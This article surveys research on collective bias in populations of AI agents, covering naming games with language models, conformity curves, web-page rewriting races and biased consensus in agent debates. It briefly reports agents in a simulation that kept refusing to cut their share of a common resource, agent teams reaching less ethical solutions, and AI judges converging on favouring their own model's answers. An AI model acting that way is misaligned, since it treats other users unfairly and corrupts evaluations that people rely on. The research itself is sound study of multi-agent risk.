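# Collective bias from many independent AI agents in an information ecosystem

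## What does it mean for a group of AI agents to be biased when no single agent intends it?

Collective bias in a population of AI agents is a systematic distortion in what the population as a whole writes, ranks, recommends or agrees on, beyond any bias its members show individually. Researchers in AI safety, information retrieval (the study of search) and the physics of complex systems work on it. Their interest has grown because AI systems increasingly read and respond to one another's output. The AI company Anthropic judged in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) that interactions between agents could plausibly come to outnumber those that involve a person.

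Web search gives a simple case. Many people now get answers from AI assistants that choose which pages to draw on, so site owners have a reason to rewrite their pages until the assistant picks them. *CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with three language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next and can therefore write, rank and answer questions. One model ranked competing pages for a query. A statistical classifier then identified which five of 25 measurable features, such as length, readability or density of citations, best distinguished the top tenth of pages from the rest. A second model, standing in for many independent publishers, rewrote about 29% of the losing pages per round to bring those features closer to the winners' average. A third model scored pages for accuracy, completeness and usefulness, but its scores did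 not affect the ranking or the rewriting.

After 20 rounds, the profile of a winning page had become a poorer guide to quality in all six domains, which ranged from retail to news. For general web queries, the rank correlation between closeness to the winning profile and judged quality fell from 0.202 to 0.095; the average drop across domains was 0.068. When Gao and colleagues had the pages rewritten towards randomly chosen features instead, the correlation hardly changed in two of the three domains they tried and fell much less in the other, so rewriting alone does not explain the decline. The drops are small, and the correlation was weak to begin with. The pages themselves did not get worse on average, and in retail they improved. But ranking success became a less reliable sign of quality, even though no component of the simulation was designed to make it so.

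Publishers have a reason to keep rewriting their pages. In the experiments of *Beyond the Vacuum* (2026), pages that nobody rewrote lost visibility once competitors rewrote theirs. Yet when 80% of competitors had done so, pages rewritten with any single strategy were less visible than an untouched page had been before anyone started. The survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) concludes that a trial on one page cannot predict what happens when everyone adopts the same technique, and that studies should compare results with 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of pages treated.

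### Agents, objectives and loops

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses its own outputs or actions in pursuit of a goal. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, reserve the term for the more autonomous and goal-directed systems, but admit that it is not always clear which systems qualify. The agents that matter here are mostly language models that write, rank or recommend. An information ecosystem consists of these agents, the people and platforms that produce, select and consume information, and the flows between them. Nachimovsky, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2025), in *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval*, divide the agents involved in search into those that formulate queries, those that write or edit documents, and those that rank documents. Different companies may build these agents for different purposes.

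Each agent has a local objective, the goal it is rewarded for, which does not refer to the state of the whole system. *RLRF* (2025) describes a training method that rewards a language model for getting its document ranked as high as possible against rivals, whose documents cannot all rise at once. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) offers a test of whether an objective belongs to the agent, which is that the agent must be able to pursue it even where it conflicts with other agents or with the system. Traders who each maximise their own profit pass the test, even though their objectives are alike, while a planner, an executor and a reviewer that jointly write one program fail it. Such teams can also cause problems, and researchers at Anthropic found that groups of agents working towards a common goal reached more effective but less ethical solutions than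 a single agent did. But a team can be checked against the purpose somebody gave it, which is not possible for a population of competing publishers because they have no common purpose.

Local objectives usually rest on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what somebody wants. Rank stands in for quality in the simulation above, and clicks for usefulness on most platforms. Lerman (2026) argues in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* that clicks and views over-represent fast, emotional reactions, because those are the easiest to observe and predict. The error then reinforces itself. People's behaviour becomes data for training the algorithm, which decides what they see, and what they see changes their behaviour. This is a feedback loop, a process in which a system's outputs alter its later inputs. The rewriting of web pages is another, since each round's winners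 come from pages rewritten in the round before.

### Biased compared with what?

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, define an individual bias as an initial statistical preference for one option over an equivalent alternative. This definition depends on the options being equivalent. Their agents had to settle on a letter of the alphabet as a shared name, and since any letter serves as well as any other, the obvious reference distribution gives every letter an equal chance. Outside such games, researchers have to choose a reference distribution and state it. Gao and colleagues used independently judged quality. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, used the group's own behaviour. They started a population from an even split between two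 opinions, noted which side it settled on, and counted it as misaligned if a different starting majority left it stuck on the other side.

Choosing a reference involves a value judgment. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, recalls an early attempt to remove gender bias from a language system. Its designers erased the association of "receptionist" with "female" but kept that of "queen" with "female", so someone had to judge which association was a stereotype and which was part of the word's meaning. More generally, Großmann notes that findings of bias depend on the metric and on what the researcher considers neutral. A claim that a population of agents is biased therefore cannot be checked unless it states its reference.

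With a reference in hand, simple bookkeeping separates the group's contribution from that of its members. Let r be the reference share of some option, b the average share it gets when each agent chooses alone, and c its share in the collective outcome. Then

c − r = (b − r) + (c − b).

The term b − r is individual bias, averaged over the agents. The term c − b is what the group adds, and "collective bias" means a systematic departure of this kind. The group can also correct its members, which happens when c is closer to r than b is.

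### Four causes of a distorted whole

The simplest cause is a bias that the individual agents share. If every agent prefers the same option, the group will too. When Flint Ashery and colleagues let their agents pick from the full alphabet, populations settled on "A" because individual agents already overwhelmingly chose it, so testing one agent would have been enough to predict the result.

A selection rule can enlarge a bias that would otherwise be slight. Suppose 101 agents choose independently between two equally good options, each favours A with probability 0.55, and a platform shows everyone only the majority's choice. A wins if at least 51 agents pick it, and the chance of that is

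P(A wins) = Σ C(101, k) × 0.55^k × 0.45^(101−k), summed over k = 51 to 101, ≈ 0.84.

On average 55.55 agents choose A, with a standard deviation of about 5, so B wins only if the number choosing A falls at least one standard deviation below the mean. Each agent's chance of choosing A is 5 percentage points above even, but A's chance of winning is 34 points above even. The majority rule adds the other 29 points. If the platform had shown the choice of one agent picked at random, A would have appeared 55% of the time. The bias grows with the number of agents. A wins the majority about 63% of the time with 11 agents and about 99.9% of the time with 1,001.

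This example uses the same arithmetic as Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result that the majority vote of a large group is very reliable even when each voter is only slightly reliable. Calling the 84% a distortion therefore depends on the premise that A and B are equally good, because if A were the true answer, the platform would be helping its readers. The example also assumes that the agents choose independently. Agents that run on the same model (a monoculture) may all err together, and in the extreme case where all 101 always agree, A wins 55% of the time, each time unanimously.

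Majority rule cannot create a bias if every agent is exactly neutral, because an option that each agent picks with probability 0.5 wins half the time. Interaction between agents can. In the naming game, the letter-choosing exercise just mentioned, Flint Ashery and colleagues found that agents with no detectable initial preference could still come to favour particular names as a group. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) then showed that interaction can strengthen a bias, create one from neutrality, or reverse one, so that the group settles on the option its members individually disfavour. When the bias reverses, testing agents individually gives the wrong direction for the group's bias.

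The remaining cause is a deliberate, coordinated campaign, where somebody intends the outcome and the natural remedy is to find and stop them. Only the selection rule and the interaction count as collective bias proper, since averaging accounts for the shared preference and intent accounts for the campaign. But a campaign and collective bias can overlap. De Marzo and colleagues put 35 agents that never changed their opinion into a population of 50 ordinary ones. On one of the two topics they illustrate, the population switched sides and stayed there after the 35 had gone. The switch was deliberately induced, but it lasted because the ordinary agents conformed to one another. Lerman similarly argues that manipulation of people on social media takes hold where emotional divisions already exist, and that pursuing the manipulators leaves the underlying mechanism in place.

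### How agents reach one another

Agents can influence one another even if nobody designed them as a group. One of the three main ways is by reading each other's messages, as in a discussion or when one system rewrites what another wrote. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles. By the eighth rewrite, the share of factual questions the model could answer correctly from the text had fallen from about 96% to under 60%. The experiment measured lost facts, not a lean in a particular direction, but it shows that errors can accumulate when nobody is trying to mislead.

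Agents may also compete for the same audience without communicating. The publishers in the opening case are linked only through the ranking. Nachimovsky and colleagues describe how the losers in such contests usually imitate the top-ranked publisher, and the documents become less varied. This has been seen in contests between human authors and now between AI agents too.

Lastly, agents may learn from the same pool of data. Text that one model publishes can later be used to train another, and repeated training like this can lead to model collapse, in which rare content disappears first. This is the slowest route and probably the hardest to observe, because the agents don't have to run at the same time.

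### An old idea and its use in AI safety

The idea that individual motives can produce a group outcome nobody sought is much older than AI. The economist Thomas Schelling gave a classic demonstration around 1970. In his model, residents of two groups occupy squares on a grid. Each resident stays put as long as a certain fraction of the neighbours in the eight surrounding squares belong to its own group, and otherwise moves. Each move changes both the neighbourhood the resident leaves and the one it enters, which may cause other residents to move too. The grid tends to sort itself into large blocks of one group even if every resident would accept being in a local minority, so a survey of their preferences would not have predicted the outcome.

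In *Agentic Microphysics*, Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026) take Schelling's model as a pattern for safety research. They distinguish risks that arise when a single agent gets tools and memory from risks that arise between agents. They argue that researchers should go beyond naming or observing the second kind and generate it from explicit local rules, to find out which rules are enough to produce it. A year earlier, Hammond and colleagues had sorted multi-agent failures into miscoordination (agents with the same goal fail to cooperate), conflict (agents with different goals end up worse off than they need be) and collusion (agents cooperate where they should compete), and listed seven risk factors behind them.

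Collective bias does not fit neatly under any of the three failures, because every agent can meet its own goals while the system as a whole drifts toward bias. It fits better among the risk factors, especially network effects and feedback loops, where Hammond and colleagues observe that a system may work as intended locally and still contribute to significant harm globally. The publishers' race does look like conflict. It closely resembles a simulation in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) in which agents drew on a shared resource, and some kept refusing to reduce their requests even though they received a report on the allocations every round. New instructions reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

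Großmann draws a stronger conclusion, arguing that alignment, the property of acting in accordance with human intentions or values, does not carry over from agents to groups and has to be established afresh at each level. The evidence for this is suggestive but mixed, as Großmann grants, because the studies define alignment differently and none of them shows that its agents were perfectly aligned before they met. The studies do support a weaker claim in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), that a system can behave badly even when its parts behave well, and that its behaviour must be judged separately, against the purpose of the whole system. Lee and colleagues argue that no existing population of AI agents yet has all the features of a society, and that the experiments capture only some of them.

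Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that their risk factors are not unique to AI. But developers can easily copy an AI agent, so AI populations may be far larger, faster and more densely connected than human ones, and many of their members may be nearly identical. Pierucci and colleagues point out that, unlike in human populations, engineers decide which AI agents see whose output, in what order and with what memory of earlier exchanges. An experimenter can therefore change one of these decisions, run the population again and see whether the bias goes away.

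## How can agents that are neutral alone become biased together?

In the naming game, Flint Ashery and colleagues found groups favouring names that their members did not seem to prefer. Two players each pick a name without conferring. Both gain if the names match and both lose if they differ, and each then plays someone else. No name is better than another, so a player's only reason to choose one is that they expect the next partner to choose it too. Researchers have used the game since the 1990s to study how shared words and customs arise without anyone imposing them, first with simple simulated agents and later with people in laboratories.

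### The game with language models

Flint Ashery and colleagues filled each population with 24 copies of the same language model. At every step, a program picked two agents at random and showed both the same ten letters, shuffled each time so that no letter benefited from its position. Each agent chose a letter without seeing the other's choice. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The program then added the meeting to each agent's memory, which listed its own choices, its partners' choices and the points from its last five meetings. Because a language model retains nothing between calls, the program supplied this memory as text in the agent's next prompt.

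The prompt described a 100-round game between Player 1 and Player 2, each trying to maximise their own points, and did not mention a group. The agent's task was to choose for Player 1. An agent therefore had a reason to match its current partner, but no reason to consider the other 22 agents or even suppose they existed. The researchers also asked for the choice before the reasoning, so that the wording of the reasoning would not influence the choice.

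They ran the game with the 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All four models date from 2023 or 2024 and are now several generations old. Populations of every model came to agree on a single letter, and they did so by population round 15 for every model except Llama 2, the weakest. Flint and colleagues define a population round as a number of meetings equal to the number of agents. Populations of 200 Llama 3 agents agreed about as quickly.

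Some letters won much more often than others, and the favourites differed from model to model. If the ten letters were interchangeable, each would have won about a tenth of the runs. The shuffling rules out list order as the cause. A preference in the individual agents is harder to rule out, because Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 agents with empty memories already chose some letters more often than others. Llama 2 and Claude agents showed no detectable preference, but there were only 20 Llama 2 populations and 27 Claude populations, which is not many for ten letters. Games with two names provide clearer evidence.

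### Two names

The researchers gave the models only two options, the letters Q and M. They first asked each model thousands of times for an opening choice, with nothing in memory, and then ran 40 populations until each agreed on a letter. The p-value in the table is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed if the model had no preference.

| Model | Opening choices of M | p-value | Populations that settled on M |
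|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48.7% of 5,000 | 0.068 | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% of 10,000 | 0.116 | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 2 | 50.1% of 10,000 | 0.849 | 36 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% of 10,000 | 0.757 | 26 of 40 |

The contrast is stark for the three Llama models. Flint Ashery and colleagues report a collective bias in every model, but Claude's result is much weaker than this suggests. A fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as Claude's 26 to 14 about 8% of the time, so these runs do not establish a collective bias in Claude by the 5% standard they applied to the opening choices. The same is true of Llama 3 with the letters F and J, where F won 24 of 40 populations. But with X and Y, and with the names Alice and Bob, one option won all 40.

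To find the source of the bias, the researchers looked at how a Llama 3.1 agent responds to its first few meetings. After a match it almost always repeats the successful letter (99.4% of the time), and after a mismatch it almost always switches to its partner's letter (97.3%). The agent treats the two letters nearly equally through the second meeting, when its average chance of choosing M is 0.487. The difference appears at the third meeting. The table pairs each two-meeting history with its mirror image, in which Q and M are exchanged.

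| Last two meetings (own choice, partner's choice) | Chance of choosing M next | Chance of choosing Q next after the mirror-image history |
|---|---|---|
| M, Q then Q, M | 0.848 | 0.451 |
| Q, Q then Q, M | 0.936 | 0.841 |
| Q, M then M, M | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| M, M then M, M | 0.999 | 0.989 |

The figure for M is higher in all four rows, whereas an agent that treated the letters alike would have equal figures in each row. The gap is tiny when the latest meeting was a success and largest after two mismatches in a row, when the agent has used both letters and failed with both. It then tends to go back to M, whichever letter its last partner used. Averaged over the eight histories in the table, the chance of choosing M is 0.563.

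Repeated pairing then compounds this lean. Agents at their third meeting say M more often, so their partners hear it more often, and more of the population's matches are on M. Since an agent hardly ever abandons a letter that has just produced a match, each extra match on M tends to lead to more. The process also starts earlier than the table implies, because random pairing mixes newcomers with agents that have already had several meetings and lean towards M.

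### What "neutral" means here

Llama 3.1 may still have an opening preference that was too small to detect in 10,000 choices (p = 0.116). The data are compatible with a true probability of choosing M anywhere from about 49.8% to 51.8%. This matters because Flint Ashery and colleagues also simulated a simple mathematical version of the game, in which a slight built-in preference for one name was enough to decide the outcome.

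Still, an undetected opening preference is a poor explanation of these results. Llama 3's opening choices leaned towards Q, if they leaned at all, yet all 40 of its populations settled on M. Llama 3.1 leaned slightly towards Q at the second meeting, so a forecast based on that lean would have been wrong. The asymmetry between the mirror-image histories is also far larger than any preference that could have gone undetected in the opening choices.

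That asymmetry, however, belongs to the individual agent. A researcher could find it by giving one agent a set of invented histories, without running a population. Flint Ashery and colleagues conclude that collective bias is hard to deduce from isolated agents. This is true of the usual test, in which a model answers a question with nothing in its memory. The collective bias arises because agents already respond unequally to certain experiences, and interacting with each other gives them those experiences.

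The unequal response does not depend on the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. The researchers tested the raw version of Llama 3.1 with two random six-character strings, which they chose because the model initially picked each with nearly equal probability (0.494 and 0.506). By the second meeting, the average probability of picking the favoured string had risen to 0.630.

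### How the size of the group changes the result

Running a language model for every choice is too slow for large populations, so Flint and colleagues, a team that includes all three researchers behind the first study, collected the model's choice probabilities in advance. With two words and a memory of up to five meetings, an agent can be in only 1,365 memory states. For each state, they gave the model the corresponding prompt and recorded the probabilities it assigned to the two words, which a language model computes before it produces any text. The simulated agents then drew their choices from a table of these probabilities. To check the table, the team compared it with actual responses from Microsoft's Phi-4 in 64 memory states. The probabilities and responses differed at the 5% level in four states, about as many as chance alone would produce.

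The method also allows a stricter definition of neutrality than testing whether a sample of choices looks uneven. The researchers called a model neutral only if its stored opening probabilities were almost exactly equal, which for two words means within one percentage point of 50%.

They applied it to Phi-4, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and Llama 3.1, using eleven pairs of words with social meaning, such as "her" and "his". Populations of 24 agents amplified some individual biases, reversed others and created new ones. Individual Llama and GPT-4o agents leaned towards "Mexican" over "American", and their populations settled on "Mexican" more often than the individual lean would suggest. Individual agents of both models were neutral between "White" and "African", but their populations favoured "African". They also leaned towards "straight" over "gay" individually, but their populations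 favoured "gay".

In the mathematical version of the game, each agent has a preference that experience never changes, and only the amplification occurs. A population can create or reverse a preference only if its agents respond differently to different histories. The direction of the bias also depends on the model. Individual agents from all four models had nearly the same opening tendency between "her" and "his", but QwQ and Phi-4 populations settled on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama populations settled on "his".

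The words were only tokens in a matching game, so a population that agrees on "gay" has not expressed an attitude towards gay people. Flint and colleagues stress that they are measuring a mismatch between individual and group choices, not a departure from human values. In a variant where agents also gave each other short reasons for their choices, interaction still created biases that grew with group size. The researchers have not yet established whether reversals also occur in that variant.

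Larger groups were more predictable. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of runs that settled on "African" was 0.599 with 3 agents, 0.720 with 10, 0.981 with 100 and 1.00 with 1,000. For every model and word pair, there was a threshold size beyond which every population that reached agreement chose the same word. The threshold was as low as 2 agents for Llama with "short" and "tall", and about 10,000 for QwQ with "Black" and "White". Size can also change the direction of the bias. Llama's reversal from "straight" to "gay" appeared only in groups of six or more, so an experiment with five agents would have missed it. Andrea Baronchelli, the study's senior author, concludes in a university statement by Quadir that testing at a single group size is not enough.

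### The mean-field equation

In a very large population the luck of individual meetings averages out, so the outcome can be calculated. The equation that Flint and colleagues use tracks how many agents are in each memory state. Let x_k be the share of agents in state k, for example the state in which an agent and its partners all said M in its last five meetings. Then

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j).

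The left side is the rate at which the share changes. Every meeting rewrites the memories of the two agents involved, so agents leave state k in proportion to the number in it, which gives the term −x_k. The double sum is the rate at which agents arrive in state k. An agent in state i meets one in state j with probability x_i x_j, and P_k(i, j) is the probability that this meeting moves the first agent into state k. If an agent's memory doesn't change, the equation counts the agent as both leaving and arriving. Physicists call this a mean-field equation because each agent in effect plays against the average of the whole population.

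The probabilities P_k(i, j) come from the stored table. If agents in state i say M with probability q_i, and agents in state j with probability q_j, then both say M with probability q_i q_j. Each agent then adds this match to its memory and, if the memory was full, removes the oldest meeting. Each of the 1,365 states has one such equation, and together the equations describe the population.

A fixed point is a set of shares at which arrivals and departures balance in every state, so the shares stay constant. Agreement on M is a fixed point if an agent whose memory contains only M always says M, and the same is true for Q. A fixed point is stable if the population returns to it after a small disturbance. Its basin of attraction is the set of starting conditions from which the population ends up there.

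A much simpler example shows how neutral agents can start out in one word's basin. Suppose that in each round every agent hears the words that three randomly drawn agents used in the round before. It adopts the majority word, with one exception: if it has heard Q twice and M once, it still says M one time in ten. If x is the share of agents saying M in one round, the expected share in the next is

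x′ = x³ + 3x²(1 − x) + 0.1 × 3x(1 − x)².

The three terms cover agents that heard M three times, agents that heard it twice, and a tenth of those that heard it once. Setting x′ equal to x gives fixed points at 0, 1 and 7/17, or about 0.41. Agreement on either word is stable. A large population moves toward all M if the share saying M starts above 41%, and toward the other word if it starts below. If the agents' opening choices are neutral, the share starts at 50%, so it rises to 54%, 59%, 66%, 76%, 87% and 96% in successive rounds.

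Size matters in the same example because luck in the opening choices can push a small group across the boundary. With 24 agents, there is about a 15% chance that fewer than 41% open with M, which gives Q the advantage. With 1,000 agents, this almost never happens. Flint and colleagues describe a similar transition in their simulations, where small groups quickly settle on whichever word happens to get ahead, but in large groups the agents' unequal responses to their histories outweigh the early luck.

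The basins differ between models. Flint and colleagues calculated in the 2025 preprint that with GPT-4o and Phi-4, agreement on either word was stable for all eleven pairs, as in the example, so the word that wins depends on which basin the population starts in. With Llama, agreement on either word was stable for only two pairs. For most of the others, agreement on only one word was stable, and a large population could not stay on the other word even if it started there. For "less" and "more", agreement on neither word was stable, and large Llama populations went on using both indefinitely.

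### Overturning a convention

The same asymmetry determines how hard it is to replace a name once everyone uses it. Flint Ashery and colleagues took populations that had settled on Q or on M and added committed agents, which always said the other letter. In a population of 48 Llama 3 agents, one committed agent was enough to move the rest from Q to M, but moving them from M to Q took six. With Llama 2 the numbers were 11 and 16 out of 24, so in one direction committed agents had to make up two thirds of the population. Llama 3.1 populations switched from Q to M without any committed agents, while the opposite change took 10 of 24.

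With Claude it took 5 of 24 in either direction, which fits the weak evidence that Claude populations favour M. The researchers ran each of these tests ten times, or three times for Llama 3, so the thresholds are rough. An earlier experiment with human players had found a threshold of about 25%. The number of agents a would-be manipulator needs therefore depends heavily on whether the population already tends towards the desired outcome.

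### Networks and mixed populations

In both studies, any agent could meet any other and all the agents in a population ran on the same model, but neither condition is likely to hold outside the laboratory. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, placed 16 agents running on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on fixed networks, where each agent could play only with its three neighbours. Across 432 runs, networks with tight clusters and longer paths between agents kept more competing letters in use than well-mixed ones. A longer memory made the clustered networks settle faster, but they stayed divided. A bias that forms in one part of a network therefore does not have to spread to the rest, and different parts may end up with different conventions.

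When the agents run on different models, some models influence the group more than others. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) reports naming games that mixed models from seven families, in which the stronger model's preferred name took over. Its explanation is that language models tend to repeat the majority word in their memory, and that larger models do so more consistently. If that holds generally, a mixed population's bias will be closer to that of its strongest member than to the average of its members.

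### Is the result an artefact?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that the agents' conventions emerged spontaneously. One of their objections is that the published code contains a pruning rule and that the convergence was a trivial consequence of it. In the classic naming game, each player keeps a list of names, and pruning means that two players who match delete every name except the matching one. This makes the same name more likely to succeed again.

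The evidence suggests that the pruning rule did not govern the language models. The description in *AI-norms*, Barrie's own copy of the code on GitHub, links the file in question to the mathematical version of the game, which the researchers ran for comparison and where pruning belongs. The histories in the original study also suggest this, since one consists of a mismatch followed by a match on M, and pruning would have erased the mismatch. In the later study, Flint and colleagues state that the agent adds the newest meeting to its memory and drops the oldest once the memory is full, and biased agreement still appears.

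In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, the original researchers, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), defend pruning as a standard part of the game instead of making this point. They also argue that, whether or not the agents pruned, a rule that treats all names alike cannot explain why one name keeps winning.

The other objection, which is harder to dismiss, is that the models may recognise the game and reproduce its known outcome, a problem researchers call data leakage. Language models are trained on a great deal of social science, quite possibly including papers about games like this one. Barrie and Törnberg showed the rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether the set-up resembled any known theory, what a player should do after a success, and how the game would end. Most of the models identified a coordination game and recommended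 repeating a successful choice, but fewer predicted that everyone would converge.

In their reply, Ashery and colleagues asked models whether they were playing with a single player or a whole population, and the models always answered a single player. The textbook strategy for two players is to keep the first name that succeeds. Ashery and colleagues argued that rigidly following this strategy in a population would leave different pairs stuck on different names, so the models cannot simply be carrying out a plan for global agreement. They also cited the committed agents, which could not have changed a predetermined outcome, and the Llama 3.1 populations that abandoned an established name unprompted, even though the known best strategy is to keep it.

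Neither set of questions settles the matter, because a model may recognise a game without using that knowledge in play, or use it without mentioning it. Barrie and Törnberg's objection weakens the claim that AI populations develop conventions for themselves, as people do. Repeating what worked and copying the partner after a failure is a sensible rule that models could easily have learned from descriptions of such games, and a population that follows it should converge. The committed-agent results are also compatible with this rule, since agents that keep failing against stubborn partners will eventually copy them. These results show that the agents are not following a fixed script, but they could still be applying a strategy learned in training.

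The objection is much weaker against the collective bias. The theory of coordination games gives no reason to prefer M to Q, or "her" to "his", and Barrie and Törnberg say almost nothing about why particular names win. Training data may still be the source of the unequal responses in a broader sense, and Flint Ashery and colleagues suspect that the statistics of the training text play a part, but the bias would still be real. Familiar associations between words cannot be the whole explanation, because when Flint Ashery and colleagues repeated the game with pairs of random strings between which Llama 3 was initially neutral, the populations still favoured one string over the other.

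## Do AI agents follow the majority, and where do their discussions drift?

In the naming game, agents learn about the group by meeting one partner at a time, and they earn points for matching. In other settings, agents can see many choices at once, such as votes, ratings or a list of replies, without any reward for agreeing. Whether a small lead grows into a consensus depends on how strongly each agent responds to that lead.

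### The response curve

Suppose a share x of a group holds option A and the rest hold B. An agent looks at the group and chooses A with probability P(x), and the graph of P(x) against x is the agent's response curve. If agents copy a randomly chosen member, the curve is the straight line P(x) = x. A lead then has no tendency to grow, because when 55% hold A, each agent has a 55% chance of choosing it next. If the curve is steeper than this line around one half, a 55% majority leads more than 55% of agents to choose A, which gives the next agents a larger majority to follow.

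De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, measured this curve for ten language models and found that nearly all of them approximately fit one formula:

P(x) = ½[1 + tanh(β(2x − 1))].

Here 2x − 1 is A's lead, the share holding A minus the share holding B, and tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The number β, which the researchers call the majority force, is the slope of the curve at x = ½. At β = 1 the curve is as steep there as the straight line. At β = 2, a group whose members all update together goes from 55% for A to 60%, 69%, 82%, 93% and 97%. At β = 0.5, the same group goes from 55% to 52.5% and then 51%. An initial lead of this size often arises by chance. If 100 agents start by tossing coins, one option or the other gets at least 55 of them more than a third of the time.

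Even when the curve is steep, some agents may not join the majority. At β = 2 the majority levels off near 98%, because an agent facing a unanimous group still chooses the other option with probability 1/(1 + e^(2β)), or about 2%. Among N agents, the expected number of dissenters is roughly N × e^(−2β), which falls below one when β exceeds half the natural logarithm of N. That threshold is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. De Marzo and colleagues derive the same threshold from the size of random fluctuations. When β is above it, the time a group needs to agree grows only logarithmically with the group's size, but when β is below it, the time grows exponentially, so a large group will in practice never agree completely.

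### A thousand agents and two meaningless options

*Science Advances* published the study in August 2026, and news coverage focused on groups of 1,000 agents. The experiment in which 35 unyielding agents switched a population's opinion is a follow-up with the same lead author. In each run, half the agents started with the opinion "k" and half with "z". A program repeatedly picked one agent at random, showed it a list of all the other agents' current opinions under random names, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The agents had no memory, and the prompt did not ask them to agree. The prompt called the other agents "friends", but the most capable models responded similarly to reworded prompts.

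With 50 agents, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 runs, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. Llama 3 70B moved towards agreement but did not reach it in the time allowed, an average of ten updates per agent. De Marzo states in the University of Konstanz's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus* that all the models followed the same mathematical law, but the 2025 version of the paper makes an exception for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which tended to go slightly against small majorities.

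For most models, the majority force weakened as the group grew. De Marzo and colleagues estimated the group size at which each model's β falls to the threshold. Agreement becomes impractical in larger groups. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest size they tried. The limit rose roughly exponentially with a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. That trend is based on fewer than ten models, all from 2023 or 2024, and the time that 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents took to agree was measured in a single run.

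The researchers compare these limits with Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain about 150 to 200 social relationships. The comparison is loose, because the agents only read a list and had no relationships to maintain. Öz (2026) points out in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* that the experiment also had no correct answers, unequal information or practical consequences.

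The limits aren't fixed properties of the models either. GPT-4o's limit in De Marzo and colleagues' experiments is about 80 agents, but Flint and colleagues found that populations of 1,000 simulated GPT-4o agents always settled on the same word in the naming game. A naming-game agent sees only its last five meetings however large the population is, whereas an agent in De Marzo and colleagues' experiments sees a list that gets longer with every extra agent. Miscounting probably isn't the reason longer lists weaken conformity, because De Marzo and colleagues found no comparable decline when they asked models only to count items in lists.

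The agreement in this experiment is not a collective bias, because neither side had an advantage. Conformity makes a group agree, but something else has to determine which option it agrees on. Most of the models slightly preferred one opinion name to the other, so the program kept randomly swapping the names to cancel that preference. With "yes" and "no", the preference for "yes" was too strong for swapping to remove.

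### Adding a small bias

In *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Okawa (2026) deliberately gave every agent in a small group a bias of known size by adding a constant to the score that the model computes for one option before it answers. The agents chose between the letters O and I, or decided whether a woman or a man, such as Jane or John, should get a supporting role. They then saw one another's answers and chose again over several rounds. Okawa also varied the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are.

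The theory behind the experiment extends the response curve. In slightly simplified notation, and leaving out chance fluctuations, A's lead m in one round becomes

m′ = tanh[(c × m + b)/T]

in the next. Here c is the combined pull of the agents that each agent can see, b is the individual bias towards A, and T is the noise, which Okawa identifies with sampling temperature. The ratio c/T plays the part of β.

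Suppose T = 1 and b = 0.05, so an agent alone chooses A 52.5% of the time. If c = 0.5, a large group that starts evenly split settles at 55%. If c = 2, the share choosing A rises to 57%, then 67%, 81% and 93%, and settles at about 98%. Testing agents individually would not reveal this difference between the groups. A group moves in the direction of the individual bias, and conformity determines how far. With only three to ten agents, chance makes the change from weak to strong amplification gradual instead of abrupt.

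Okawa's results broadly followed this pattern. At low temperatures, groups turned weak biases into near-unanimity, often within a few rounds. This happened much less at high temperatures. Okawa also tried two more realistic tasks. In one, ten agents running on GPT-4.1 Nano built share portfolios. At temperatures below about 0.5, they quickly converged on portfolios heavy in American shares, which also earned lower returns. In the other, six copies of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 judged pairs of answers, one from each model. At low temperatures, they converged on favouring their own model's answers and agreed less with human judges.

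Okawa overstates many of the letter and name results by reasoning that any consensus reflects bias when no answer is correct. These results give the size of the group's lead but not which option led, so a model whose groups unanimously chose O in half the runs and I in the other half would get the maximum score despite favouring neither letter. The portfolio and judging results do not have this problem because they measure movement towards a named option. Okawa also recorded which option led in a test with groups of three, and found that groups mixing GPT-4.1, Llama and DeepSeek models reached a weaker biased consensus than groups of identical agents.

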